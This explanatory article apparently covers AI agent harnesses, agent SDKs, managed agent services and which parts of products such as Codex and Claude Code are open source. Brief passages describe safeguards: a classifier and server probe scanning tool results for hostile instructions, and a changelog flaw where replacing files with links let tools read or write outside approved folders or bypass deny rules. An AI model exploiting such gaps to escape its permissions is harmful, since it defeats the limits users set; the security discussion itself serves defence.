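# Open-source AI agent frameworks and proprietary agent products: what is public in the agent stack

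## What are the parts of an AI agent, and what makes a part public?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task over several steps, acting on files, web pages or other programs. The language model, or model, is a trained neural network that reads text or other input and produces the next piece of output. It cannot open a file or run a command on its own. The harness, the software around the model, supplies instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model proposes, returns the results and enforces limits. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes this as "Agent = Model + Harness".

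The best-known agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write code. These are agent products, meaning people can use them without building anything themselves. Both companies publish material about their agents, from source code to manuals, but keep some of the software closed. Calling an agent "open" or "public" can therefore mean different things, depending on which part is meant and what the company lets outsiders do with it.

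### One task, from request to result

Anthropic's developer documentation page *How the agent loop works* works through an example in which a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (A test is a short program that checks whether other code behaves correctly.) *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the equivalent steps for Codex. Some of these steps run on the client side (the user's machine) and others on the server side (the company's machines). Outsiders can inspect the client-side software to some degree, but not the server-side software.

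The user types the request into the user interface, which usually runs on the client. For Claude Code, this may be a terminal window, a desktop app, a code editor or a web page, all of which use the same underlying loop, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Codex's web app, command-line program, editor extension and Mac app likewise all run on one harness (Chen, 2026, *Unlocking the Codex harness*).

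The next part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives the model before the user's request. Claude Code's instructions cover how to use tools, behave safely and format answers, and Anthropic says the harness sends them ahead of the conversation on every request. Codex reads its instructions from a file that OpenAI bundles into the client, unless the user has named a different one. OpenAI's server then adds its own system message, whose contents the client can't control.

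The harness also assembles the context, which is everything else the model will see. In Codex, the client does most of this work. It writes a description of the sandbox and the permission rules, adds any project instructions the user has saved, states the current folder and the type of shell, and puts the user's request last. It also sends a list of the available tools. The server then decides the order in which the system message, the tools and the instructions appear at the start of the final prompt.

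The model call normally happens on the server. The client sends the assembled material over the internet, the server converts it into tokens (the numbered fragments of text that a model processes), and the model generates new tokens. Users who have downloaded a model can run this step on their own computer, but the models behind Claude Code and Codex are not available to download.

In the auth.ts example, the first reply is a tool request, a structured piece of text that names a tool (here the command shell) and the command to run, `npm test`. Before anything runs on the user's machine, the client reads the request and checks whether it is permitted. Claude Code checks the user's deny rules first, then the rules that require asking the user, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If the request is denied, the harness sends the model a rejection message instead of a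 result, and the model typically tries something else.

This check usually runs on the client, though not always entirely. Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier model, rather than the user, reviews most actions. Auto mode also uses a probe on Anthropic's servers to scan tool results for hostile instructions. Someone reading the client's code could find where it calls such a service, but not how the service produces its verdicts.

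After approving the command, the harness runs it, ideally in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and network addresses the command can reach. In a local session, this happens on the client side. The sandbox may cover less than a user would expect. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside services, have to enforce their own limits.

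*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) separates permissions from sandboxing because either can fail while the other works. A process inside a sound sandbox can still delete project files that nobody authorised it to delete, and a strict approval rule does not stop a process that has already escaped its sandbox.

The test command reports three failures. The harness appends this result to the conversation and calls the model again. Codex resends the whole history each time so the server does not need to store the conversation between calls. In the second turn of Anthropic's example, the model outputs tool calls to read auth.ts and its test file. In the third, it outputs calls to make an edit and run the tests again, and all three tests pass. The agent loop is this cycle in which the model outputs a proposed action, the harness carries it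 out, and the result goes back to the model.

Long tasks fill the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle in one call. The harness then performs context compaction, replacing the older part of the conversation with something shorter. After every tool result, the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks whether compaction is needed. Claude Code writes a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Codex used to write a readable summary too, but it now calls a special service on OpenAI's servers, which returns a shortened history that includes an encrypted item. The Codex client's full source code shows what triggers compaction and what the client does with the encrypted item, but not what the item contains.

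The loop stops when the model replies without requesting a tool, in this case with a message that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. The client detects this and returns control to the user. A developer can also limit the number of turns or the money spent, though Anthropic's developer kit sets neither limit by default. With a limit of two tool-using turns, the agent in the example would have stopped before it edited anything.

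All of this describes an agent that runs on the user's own computer. In a cloud session, the harness and the sandbox also run on remote machines, which belong to the company by default, and the user's computer runs little more than the interface. In a managed agent service, a company likewise runs the agent loop on its own servers and sells access through a programming interface.

### Harness, framework, SDK and orchestration

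Gertler and colleagues observe that "harness" has no settled definition. Older papers often use "scaffold" instead. Some writers reserve "scaffold" for what exists before a run starts, such as the system prompt and the tool list, and use "harness" for what executes the run. Gertler and colleagues drop the distinction because real systems keep rebuilding the scaffold while they run.

Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, offers a stricter test. A system is an agent harness if, and only if, it meets four conditions while it is running:

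- T1, a loop. The system alternates reasoning, action and observation, and each step depends on what the previous one turned up.
- T2, tools. The model can change something outside itself, for example by editing a file. The ability to read is not enough.
- T3, context management. The system chooses what enters and leaves the model's context according to the content of the task. Cutting off old text because the window is full does not count.
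- T4, control. At least one check or limit works whether or not the model cooperates. A cap on tool calls qualifies; a line printed to a log does not.

Macedo's test excludes inline autocomplete, such as the original completion feature of GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. Autocomplete uses a language model, sits inside a code editor and often appears in lists of AI coding tools, but it runs no loop, changes nothing in the repository until the programmer accepts a suggestion, and performs no verification or containment. Cline also runs inside a code editor, but it passes the test because it plans a task, edits files, runs commands and asks for approval before sensitive actions.

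The test is less exact in practice than on paper. Macedo applied it to six systems that people already called harnesses, and concedes that their passing shows little. One of the six, the terminal tool Aider, meets T4 because it records every edit in version control, where a person can review and undo it. This record is more useful than a log line, but it does not change the course of the run either, which was the reason for rejecting the log line. T1 and T2 are easier to apply, and most of the distinction between harnesses and related systems depends on them.

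An agent framework, like LangGraph or CrewAI, is a general library that developers use to build their own agents. Frameworks provide ways to compose agents, such as roles and conversation protocols. Macedo places them a level above the harness, although many include a small harness of their own.

Macedo uses "agent SDK" (software development kit) to mean a set of building blocks from which the developer still has to construct the loop. Companies use the term more loosely. Anthropic's Agent SDK includes a complete copy of Claude Code and runs the same loop, so it is a harness by Macedo's criteria. "Agents SDK" can therefore mean either a general framework or a programming interface for a company's own product.

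Orchestration logic is the part of the harness, and of the servers behind it, that determines what the model sees, which tools run and in what order, and when to stop or ask a person. It also manages subagents, which are additional agents that work on part of the task in their own context and report back. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* counts routing subtasks to different models as orchestration too. The test-fixing example needs little orchestration, but restructuring a large codebase might need a great deal. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the whole harness largely in terms of orchestration decisions.

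### Five things that people call "public"

Open-source code comes with a licence that lets anyone read, change, use and redistribute it. The command-line version of Codex is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, so an outsider can study it, fix it, or build a competing product from it. However, the term usually applies to particular pieces of code rather than to everything a company makes. OpenHands' *Introduction*, the entry page to an open platform for coding agents, tells readers to check the licence of each repository instead of assuming one licence covers them all.

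Anyone can read code that is "source-available", as it is often called, but its licence restricts what they may do with it. Most of the code in OpenHands, for example, carries the permissive MIT licence. Its enterprise directory is public on the same site, but anyone who wants to run that code for more than a month has to buy a licence. The *Community license* for n8n, a workflow automation tool, follows the "fair-code" model, which keeps source code public but restricts its commercial use. Anthropic uses the phrase "source-available, not open source" for the document-editing skills it publishes for Claude (a skill is a folder of instructions that the model can load when needed). Source-available code may be as good as open source for an auditor who only wants to read it, but it is much less useful to a competitor or an independent developer.

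Some companies ship code to the user's machine that people cannot easily read. In early 2026, Claude Code was a single JavaScript file of about 13 megabytes that Anthropic had minified, meaning that a tool had removed the spacing and shortened the names. Anyone could open the file, and a patient expert could work out a good deal from it. Anthropic's current documentation refers to a native binary, a packaged program that the computer runs directly. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* reserves all rights in Claude Code and forbids companies that include it in their own products from modifying the binary. In March 2026, Anthropic also released the readable source by mistake, as Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported, but an accidental release does not grant anyone a licence.

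Documentation and prompts can be public even when the code is closed. Anthropic's manuals explain the order of the permission rules, the purpose of compaction and much else about its closed-source harness. But a manual is the company's own description of the software, and it can become outdated. When version 2.1.283 changed the default permission mode, older descriptions of that default became wrong. A published prompt is stronger evidence because it is text that the model receives, not a summary of it. The evidence is stronger still when the code that sends the prompt is also open. The Codex prompts are in the same public repository as the client, so a reader can trace a prompt from its file to the outgoing request.

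In the weakest sense, a part is public if people can use it. Anyone with a suitable account can use Codex on the web, although OpenAI's *Open source* lists it as closed. Users can learn something by testing how it behaves, but they cannot see why it behaves that way. Codex on the web also runs on an open-source harness, which shows why each part of an agent has to be judged separately.

### Open weights and open harnesses

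A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A model has open weights when its developer lets anyone download them. Whether to open the harness is a separate decision, often made by a different company. Both open-weight and closed-weight models are used with open and closed harnesses.

TinyAgent, a teaching example in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026), uses open code and an open model. Its roughly 600 lines of open-source Python turn a local copy of Gemma 4, a Google model with downloadable weights, into an agent. A reader can inspect both parts and run the agent without calling any company's server.

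Codex has an open harness but closed weights. In *Codex as a platform*, Bonamy and Choi (2026) invite developers to inspect and adapt the harness, and add that "model access and managed services remain separate". The Claude Code harness and the weights of the Claude models are both closed.

The remaining combination, a closed harness with open weights, gets less attention. Cursor, a code editor with a proprietary agent, is a likely example because its maker has built on a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Outsiders can download and test such models, but the downloads don't include the instructions, tools and limits that Cursor adds.

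Users can also combine harnesses and models from different sources. For example, they can point the Codex client at any server that supports the same programming interface, including one that runs an open-weight model. A third-party harness is one made by someone other than the company whose model it calls. Grootendorst compares four open-source third-party harnesses and finds that the same model inside each makes "four completely different agents".

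Separately licensed parts may not work equally well in every pairing. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that developers now train frontier models with particular harnesses in the loop. A model may therefore have adapted to one set of tools and conventions before anyone outside the company uses it. Gertler and colleagues conclude from this that a description of a harness should also record the exact model version that ran in it.

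## What does a company release when it releases an agents SDK?

A developer who wants an agent inside their own software can write the agent loop from scratch or start from a model company's release. These releases have similar names but contain different things. OpenAI offers an Agents SDK, a Codex SDK and an Agents API, and Anthropic offers an Agent SDK and Managed Agents.

Agents SDKs fall into three kinds: general frameworks, managed agent services and product SDKs. A product SDK lets a developer's program control the harness that the company uses in its own agent.

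| Release | Kind | Where the loop runs | Can outsiders read the loop's source code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | General framework | Inside the developer's application | Yes |
| Codex SDK and app-server | Product SDK | In a Codex process that the application controls | Yes |
| Claude Agent SDK | Product SDK | In a Claude Code process that the SDK starts | No |
| OpenAI Agents API | Managed service | On OpenAI's servers | The core harness, but not the service around it |
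| Claude Managed Agents | Managed service | On Anthropic's servers or, in a private beta, the customer's | No |

### General frameworks

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a general framework, like Google's Agent Development Kit and LangGraph. Willison (2025) noted at its launch, in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, that it replaced an OpenAI research project called Swarm. OpenAI publishes the source code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. The November 2026 version works with more than 100 language models besides OpenAI's, according to OpenAI (2026). Outsiders can report bugs and change their own copies of the code, but OpenAI accepts code changes only from approved collaborators.

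The framework's main component is the runner, the code that executes the agent loop. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes what it does:

1. The runner sends the current agent's instructions and input to the model.
2. If the model returns a final answer and requests no tools, the runner passes the answer to the application and stops.
3. If the model requests a handoff to another agent, the runner makes that agent the current one and returns to step 1.
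4. If the model requests tools, the runner executes them, adds the results to the input and returns to step 1.
5. If the run exceeds the developer's limit on turns, the runner stops with an error.

An "agent" in this framework is a configuration made up of a name, instructions, a set of tools and a list of other agents that can take over. When another agent takes over, called a handoff, it receives the full transcript so far by default. Developers can supply a function that edits the transcript first, or switch on a beta feature that collapses it into a single message. They can also edit the complete input just before each model call. OpenAI's example of such an edit keeps only the five most recent items.

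The framework also provides guardrails (checks on an agent's inputs and outputs), pauses for human approval and storage for conversations. Its tracing feature records each run so that a developer can debug it. A "sandbox agent" can edit files and run commands in a restricted environment on the developer's computer, in a container or with an outside provider.

Developers get a framework that they have to turn into a finished agent. The example in OpenAI's *Quickstart* is a history tutor with two sentences of instructions and one tool, which always returns the fact that sharks are older than trees. A coding product needs a much longer system prompt, reliable editing tools, rules for using subagents and a policy for shortening the conversation. The framework has a place for each of these, but the developer has to supply most of the content. Its source code shows how an agent loop can work but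 doesn't include OpenAI's configuration of the agents it sells.

Some of a framework's functions can also depend on closed servers. For example, a developer can keep the conversation history in their own database, or let OpenAI store it and keep only an ID. The second option is less work, but it puts the history outside the developer's own systems.

OpenAI has since moved the framework closer to a product harness. In April 2026 it added memory, sandbox support and file tools like those in Codex, according to Runloop's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and Microsoft Agree That the Harness Is the Product* (2026). (Runloop sells sandboxes that OpenAI's framework supports.) OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* argued that frameworks built for any model do not make full use of the best models, and that model companies' own SDKs "often lack enough visibility into the harness". OpenAI was promoting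 its own framework, but the second criticism applies to Anthropic's SDK.

### Product SDKs

The Claude Agent SDK lets Python or TypeScript programs use Claude Code, but it does not give developers readable code for the agent loop. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* describes the SDK as "a library that runs the Claude Code binary". An earlier copy said that the library "runs the agent loop in your own process", which could have led a developer to expect the library to contain the loop itself.

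Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* explains that when the developer's program calls the `query()` function, the SDK starts a separate `claude` program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it. That program controls the command shell and writes the session transcript to disk. Each simultaneous session needs its own copy of the program.

The packaging confirms that Claude Code, a closed program, runs the agent loop. The build script in Anthropic's *claude-agent-sdk 0.2.188* (2026) downloads Claude Code for the developer's operating system and puts it inside the Python package. The TypeScript version also needs the compiled program. If a developer packs an application into a single file, the SDK can no longer find Claude Code, and Anthropic's instructions in *Claude Agent SDK* are to extract it and supply its location. The SDK passes settings and messages to Claude Code and runs any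 custom tools the developer has written.

Even the wrapper may be less open in TypeScript than in Python. In May 2026, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed the public TypeScript repository as 142 kilobytes, with shell as its main language. This suggests that the repository did not hold the library's TypeScript source, although repository statistics are only indirect evidence.

The licence terms are also mixed. The Python package carries an MIT label, but according to its description, use of the SDK is "governed by Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service", except for any component whose licence file names a different licence. The most natural reading is that the MIT licence covers the Python wrapper and Anthropic's terms cover the Claude Code program inside the package. On that reading, a developer could copy and modify the wrapper, but it cannot run an agent without the program,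 over which Anthropic reserves all rights.

Developers can still control a good deal from outside. They can choose tools, set permissions, define subagents and write hooks, which are functions that Claude Code calls at set points in the loop. In one of Anthropic's examples, a hook blocks any shell command that contains `foo.sh`. The developer can read and change the hook, but the code that calls it is inside the closed program. The SDK can also export records of which tools ran and how long they took, but these omit prompt text and tool inputs unless the developer asks for them.

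Developers have to rely on the manual for behaviour that they could otherwise check in the code. Two cases show why this matters:

- **Memory.** Claude Code can save notes about a project and load them into the system prompt in later sessions. It does this even when the developer has told the SDK to load no settings from disk. A separate setting turns the feature off. Anthropic warns that, in a container shared by several customers, memory files can carry one customer's information into another's session.
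- **Changes to the prompt.** By default, Claude Code records the system prompt at the start of a session and reuses it. A developer who rewrites a custom prompt and resumes an old session will see no effect until the harness compacts the conversation. This default applies from version 2.1.265 of the program. Earlier versions recorded a custom prompt only on request.

Each SDK version comes with a specific version of Claude Code, so updating the SDK can also change the closed harness. Anthropic published 12 versions of the Python package between November 3 and November 23, 2026. Developers can read a list of changes for each version but cannot compare the harness's old and new source code.

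The package also leaves out the data a company can use to improve its harness. Anthropic collects usage data from the SDK, including whether users accept or reject code, along with related conversations. A company could use such records to learn which prompts and tools work best, but developers who install the SDK receive only the finished program.

OpenAI's Codex SDK is a product SDK with an open harness. According to OpenAI, its source code is in the same public repository as the Codex command-line program, so a developer can follow a request from the SDK into the agent loop. Bonamy and Choi describe three ways to use the harness from other software. The command `codex exec` runs a single task from a script. The Codex SDK starts, resumes and follows tasks from application code. The app-server keeps a conversation open and lets the application control the agent directly, including by interrupting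 it and answering its requests for approval.

Bonamy and Choi demonstrate the app-server with Relay, a sample program for managing shipments. A user selects a delayed shipment and clicks a button to compare the options. Relay supplies the shipment's details and tools for looking up current data, while Codex runs the loop. If the agent proposes to rebook the shipment, Relay prompts a person to approve it. The code that connects Relay to the model is public.

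### The same task in a framework and a product SDK

Suppose a developer wants one agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts and a second agent to review the fix for security problems. In the simplified pseudocode below, the first version follows the OpenAI Agents SDK and the second follows the Python version of the Claude Agent SDK. OPEN marks a step in code that the developer can read, and CLOSED marks a step in code that they can't. MODEL marks a choice the model makes, which the developer could not explain from the harness's source code in either version.

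**General framework**

```
reviewer = Agent(
    instructions = "Check the fix for security problems.",
    tools = [read_file])

fixer = Agent(
    instructions = "Fix the tests, then hand off to the reviewer.",
    tools = [read_file, edit_file, run_tests],
    handoffs = [reviewer])

run(fixer, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", max_turns = 20)

# Inside run(), on every turn:
    stop with an error if over the turn limit       # OPEN
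    choose the instructions and history to send     # OPEN
    get the next step from the model                # MODEL
    if it is a tool call, run the tool              # OPEN
    if it is a handoff, pass on the transcript      # OPEN
        and make the reviewer the current agent     # OPEN
    if it is a final answer, return it              # OPEN
```

**Product SDK**

```
reviewer = Subagent(
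    description = "Reviews code changes for security",
    prompt = "Check the fix for security problems.",
    tools = ["Read"],
    max_turns = 5)

query("Fix the failing tests in auth.ts, then have
       the reviewer check the fix.",
      agents = [reviewer], max_turns = 20)

# Inside query():
start claude and send it the task and settings      # OPEN
    build the system prompt and load memory         # CLOSED
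    choose the tools and history to send            # CLOSED
    get the next step from the model                # MODEL
    check the step against the permission rules     # CLOSED
    run the tool and format the result              # CLOSED
    start the reviewer and set up its context       # CLOSED
    compact the history if it is too long           # CLOSED
    stop or begin another turn                      # CLOSED
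return each message to the developer's program      # OPEN
```

The product SDK saves the developer a lot of work because Claude Code already has tools for reading and editing files and running commands, as well as a permission system and context compaction. In the framework version, the developer has to write or configure `edit_file` and `run_tests` and add a way to handle long conversations.

The framework makes it easier to find out why something went wrong. If the reviewer misses a security problem, the developer can check what the handoff passed to the reviewer, find the code responsible and change it. With the product SDK, the developer can rewrite the reviewer's prompt and read the messages that come back, but cannot read the code that sets up its context.

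Developers can still learn something about a step labeled CLOSED. For example, Anthropic documents the order in which Claude Code applies permission rules. Developers can also send the program's model requests through their own proxy server and log them, which would show what left the machine in a particular run. They would still have to infer the general rule from the runs they logged.

With the Codex SDK, most of the CLOSED labels in the second version would change to OPEN. The main exceptions would be steps that run on OpenAI's servers, such as compaction.

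### Managed agent services

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) points out that an agent that works unattended for hours needs somewhere to run code, access to the customer's data and a record of what it did. A managed agent service supplies these along with the harness, and the developer's application sends it tasks and receives updates.

In Claude Managed Agents, a developer chooses the model, writes the agent's system prompt, and selects its tools, skills and MCP servers. The developer then chooses an environment, the sandbox in which the agent will work. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* explains that each task runs as a session, during which the application can send further instructions or interrupt the agent. Anthropic's harness runs the agent loop and handles compaction and prompt caching (reusing work on text the model has already processed).

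Developers can download the full event history of each session and use Anthropic's web console to inspect tool calls and failures, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*. But the code that assembled the agent's context or triggered compaction stays with Anthropic.

Anthropic runs the harness and stores the session history even if a company keeps the sandbox on its own machines so that its code stays there.

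On November 12, 2026, Anthropic announced a private beta in which customers can host the harness too. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) states that the customer operates the server, the database and the machines that run the agent's tools. The customer also holds the passwords and session history, and can send model requests to Anthropic, a cloud provider or its own gateway. The model does not run on the customer's machines unless the customer has a separate arrangement for that.

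Self-hosting Managed Agents gives the customer much more control over data. The hosted version stores sessions on Anthropic's servers and does not qualify for the company's zero data retention arrangement. The self-hosted version can qualify because the customer stores the sessions. The customer could also watch the server's network traffic and examine its database. But hosting a program does not by itself give anyone its source code or the right to change it, as with the Claude Agent SDK. The general public also has nothing to inspect while the self-hosted version is in private beta.

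OpenAI released its Agents API in public beta on September 10, 2026. The service uses the same harness as Codex, and OpenAI invites developers to study the harness's "core logic" in the public repository (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). OpenAI runs the harness, saves the sessions and recovers them after failures. Customers can learn much more from the public code than they could from a closed service, but they cannot examine the copy on OpenAI's servers to confirm that it matches.

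The Agents API offers less control over data than the self-hosted version of Managed Agents. Customers can use their own sandbox, but OpenAI's *Agents API* warns that this does not make the service eligible for zero data retention. In April 2026, OpenAI had criticized managed services for limiting where agents run and how they reach sensitive data, Runloop reported. OpenAI now presents the Agents API and the Agents SDK as alternatives, and says the SDK suits developers whose own servers handle deployment, storage and approvals.

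When Anthropic launched Managed Agents in April 2026, it charged eight cents for each hour a session ran, on top of the price of the model. OpenAI charges for the model and tools but adds no fee for the Agents API. Google also sells a managed service, called Vertex AI Agent Engine, and Microsoft sells one called Foundry Agent Service.

### Open protocols and file formats

Companies also publish standards that let one company's agent work with another's tools and files. These standards cover the connections between parts of an agent, so a company can adopt them without publishing the parts.

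The Model Context Protocol defines how a harness connects to a tool. A tool server sends the harness a list of its tools, with each tool's description and required inputs. When the model requests a tool, the harness sends the request to the server, which returns the result. The Python packages for the OpenAI Agents SDK and the Claude Agent SDK both depend on the open-source library `mcp`. A company can therefore write one tool server and connect it to both an open harness and a closed one.

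The protocol leaves many decisions to the harness, so two agents can follow it correctly and still behave differently with the same tools. One harness may give the model every tool description at the start, while another loads descriptions only when they seem relevant, as the Agents API does with its "tool search" feature. Harnesses can also differ in when they ask the user for approval and how much of a long result they keep.

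AGENTS.md is a text file format that a project's owners use to give coding agents instructions, such as how to run the tests or which style to follow. OpenAI uses one in the Agents SDK's own repository. A file list in Morph's *openai-agents-python* shows a 12.4-kilobyte AGENTS.md next to a 41-byte CLAUDE.md, the equivalent file for Claude Code. The CLAUDE.md has room for about one sentence, which probably directs Claude Code to the longer file.

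Anyone can read the instructions in an AGENTS.md file, but the format does not determine where a harness puts them in the prompt or whether the harness keeps them when it compacts a long conversation. A developer needs the harness's source code or reliable documentation to find out.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025, now looks after both standards. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md. The payments company Block also contributed goose, a complete open-source agent. Anthropic did not contribute the Claude Code harness, which supports the protocol but remains closed.

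## Which parts of the leading agent products can outsiders read?

In late 2026, outsiders can read the full client harnesses of Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. (A CLI, or command-line interface, is a program people use by typing in a terminal.) They cannot read those of Claude Code, Cursor or Antigravity CLI. Google has replaced Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI for most individual users. No large model company publishes all the orchestration logic that runs on its servers. Several independent projects publish a complete harness and let the user choose the model.

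ChatGPT's agent mode operates a browser and a terminal on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and its deep research mode searches the web and writes a report. Cognition's Devin is a coding agent that works on a remote machine. Manus is a general-purpose agent that also runs remotely. Among the independent projects in the table, OpenCode and Pi are coding agents for the terminal. Hermes, from the AI company Nous Research, and OpenClaw are personal assistants that people can run on their own machines and contact through chat apps.

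"Open" in the table means open source. "Varies" means the product uses models from more than one company, so the answer depends on the model.

| Product | Client harness | System prompt | Server orchestration | Model weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Open | Published, but OpenAI's server adds a message | Closed | Closed by default | Apache 2.0 |
| Codex web | Runs remotely; core harness open | Partly published | Closed around the core harness | Closed | Proprietary |
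| Claude Code | Closed | Not officially published | Closed | Closed | All rights reserved |
| Gemini CLI | Open | Published | Closed | Closed | Apache 2.0 |
| Antigravity CLI | Closed | Not published | Closed | Mostly closed | Proprietary |
| ChatGPT agent and deep research | Runs remotely; closed | Not published | Closed | Closed | Proprietary |
| Cursor | Closed | Not published | Closed | Varies | Proprietary |
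| Devin | Closed | Not published | Closed | Varies | Proprietary |
| Manus | Runs remotely; closed | Not published | Closed | Varies | Proprietary |
| OpenHands | Open | Published | Not needed for local use | User's choice | MIT, except the enterprise directory |
| OpenCode | Open | Published | Not needed for local use | User's choice | MIT |
| Pi | Open | Published | Not needed for local use | User's choice | MIT |
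| Hermes | Open | Published | Not needed for local use | User's choice | MIT |
| OpenClaw | Open | Published | Not needed for local use | User's choice | MIT |

The evidence for these rows varies in age. It runs to October or November 2026 for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI, and to September for Codex. The rows for ChatGPT's agent and Manus depend on a survey with a cutoff of December 31, 2025. The rows for Cursor, Devin, Pi, Hermes and OpenClaw, and the entry for OpenCode's licence, describe the situation in early 2026. A company can publish a closed harness or change a project's licence at any time, so anyone relying on a row should check the project's current licence file first.

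### Codex, component by component

"Codex" is the name of several products, and OpenAI has opened some of them. OpenAI keeps a list of the components with a link to the code for each open one:

- **Open source:** the command-line program, the Codex SDK, the app-server, a collection of skills, and the "universal cloud environment", the base environment in which Codex's cloud tasks run.
- **Not open source:** the extension for code editors, and Codex web.

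The list does not mention the Codex desktop app.

The Codex editor extension is closed, but it runs on the same open harness as the command-line program. Outsiders can read the harness, but not the code for the extension's panels and buttons or the code that gathers information from the editor. Other companies can also write their own version, as GitHub and JetBrains have done by building Codex into their editing tools.

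Outsiders can read less of Codex web. The core harness and the base environment are public, so an outsider can run a similar agent on a similar machine. The service that receives a task, assigns it to a machine and handles failures is closed. As with the Agents API, outsiders cannot check which version of the harness the service runs.

The code for OpenAI's Codex harness had been public for well over a year when news reports such as *OpenAI opens Codex Harness under Apache-2.0 on August 20* (Reed, 2026) presented it as a new release.

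Copying a software repository also copies its dated history of changes. The history in Agent IDE, a modified copy of Codex, shows that OpenAI (2025) added the licence file on April 16, 2025, and that the folder with the command-line program was there the same day. Programmers can alter such dates, but a separate record from Ecosyste.ms supports these. It lists April 13, 2025 as the date OpenAI created the repository. When Ecosyste.ms checked the repository on May 12, 2025, the licence was Apache 2.0 and 22,063 people had starred the project, so it was public by then.

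The SDK and the app-server are harder to date. OpenAI's list already included both in May 2026, three months before the supposed release, so each was first published in or before that month. The list is an imperfect guide, though, because another version of OpenAI's page leaves out the app-server.

In their August 14 post, which probably prompted the news reports, Bonamy and Choi described the command-line program, app-server and SDK as open source but did not say that any of them was newly open.

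The code that OpenAI published in April 2025 also differs a lot from the current harness. Ecosyste.ms recorded its main language as TypeScript in May 2025, and OpenAI later rewrote the harness in Rust. The app-server belongs to the Rust version. OpenAI's repository contained 5,523 recorded changes by April 2026. Outsiders can read them to see when a prompt or permission rule changed, which they can't do for any of the closed products in the table.

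### Claude Code and the other closed products

Claude Code also has a public GitHub repository, where outsiders can read its plugins but not the harness that runs them. Having a public repository can make Claude Code look open source. Anthropic's *Claude Code*, the repository's front page, has installation instructions, a place to report bugs and the plugins, which add commands and agents.

The licence file in Claude Code's repository and Anthropic's documentation both reserve all rights, according to *Is Claude Code Open Source?*, a guide on software vendor Fast.io's website. On October 21, 2026, *Claude Code in 2026* (2026), from the software directory Inferse, still listed Claude Code as not open source.

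Unlike with Codex, it makes no difference which version of Claude Code a person uses, because the harness is closed in all of them.

Anthropic publishes a detailed record of changes to Claude Code. The *Changelog* for version 2.1.251 describes a flaw in the tools that read and edit files. Claude Code checked whether a tool was allowed to use a file, but the file could be replaced with a link to another location before the tool opened it. The tool could then read or write outside the folder the user had approved. Another entry describes search tools that ignored the user's rules against reading certain files if they reached those files through a link.

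A company that uses Claude Code can learn from these entries that older versions had the flaws and that it should update, but not whether the fixes are complete. A security researcher could look for the same kind of flaw in Codex's source and check the fix line by line.

Remote products give outsiders even less to examine. Claude Code installs a program on the user's machine, where an expert can watch which files it opens and which servers it contacts. ChatGPT's agent runs on OpenAI's virtual computer, and Manus also runs remotely, so users see only what the interface displays, such as web pages, messages and finished files. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's agent attaches a digital signature to each request it sends to a website. The site can check the signature against a public key to confirm where the request came from, but can't learn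 from it why the agent sent the request.

Cursor and Devin are closed products from companies that built their businesses on agents. Both companies use models from other developers, so much of what they sell is their own instructions, tools and orchestration logic. By contrast, OpenAI and Google also earn money when an open harness sends requests to their models.

### The independent open harnesses

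OpenHands, OpenCode, Pi, Hermes and OpenClaw publish their system prompts, tool definitions, permission checks and the code that decides what to keep in a long conversation, all of which are closed in Claude Code and Cursor. A user can run any of the five without the project's servers and, with a local open-weight model, without any company's servers.

OpenCode's *The open source AI coding agent* advertises access to more than 75 model providers, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, as well as local models. Someone who uses OpenCode with Claude can read exactly what the harness sends to Anthropic but, like a Claude Code user, cannot see what happens to the request after it arrives.

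Open projects can also have paid services. The company behind OpenCode sells Zen, which provides access to a selection of models it has tested with the harness. OpenCode works without Zen, just as OpenHands works without its enterprise code.

OpenCode is a large project. It reports 195,000 GitHub stars, 950 contributors and more than 16 million developers using it each month. The monthly user figure is the company's own, and stars show interest rather than use. For comparison, Google reported a little over 100,000 stars for Gemini CLI in May 2026.

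The licences also let developers build on another project without needing its author's permission. In early 2026, OpenClaw ran on Pi's agent loop, so OpenClaw's developers could concentrate on connecting the agent to chat apps and other services.

### How common are open harnesses?

The best available count of open and closed agents comes from Staufer and colleagues, who documented 30 widely used agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. They classed 23 as fully closed. The developers of the other seven had opened an agent framework or harness: Alibaba's MobileAgent, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Gemini CLI, n8n's agents, Codex and WRITER.

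The researchers started with 95 candidates and applied three sets of criteria. First, an agent had to work with some independence, pursue complex goals, act on its environment and handle a range of tasks. Among other things, it had to be able to make at least three tool calls reliably without step-by-step instructions. Second, it had to be important by at least one measure, such as 10,000 online searches, 20,000 GitHub stars for an open-source project, or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Third, it had to be a publicly available, general-purpose product that people could use without programming skills.

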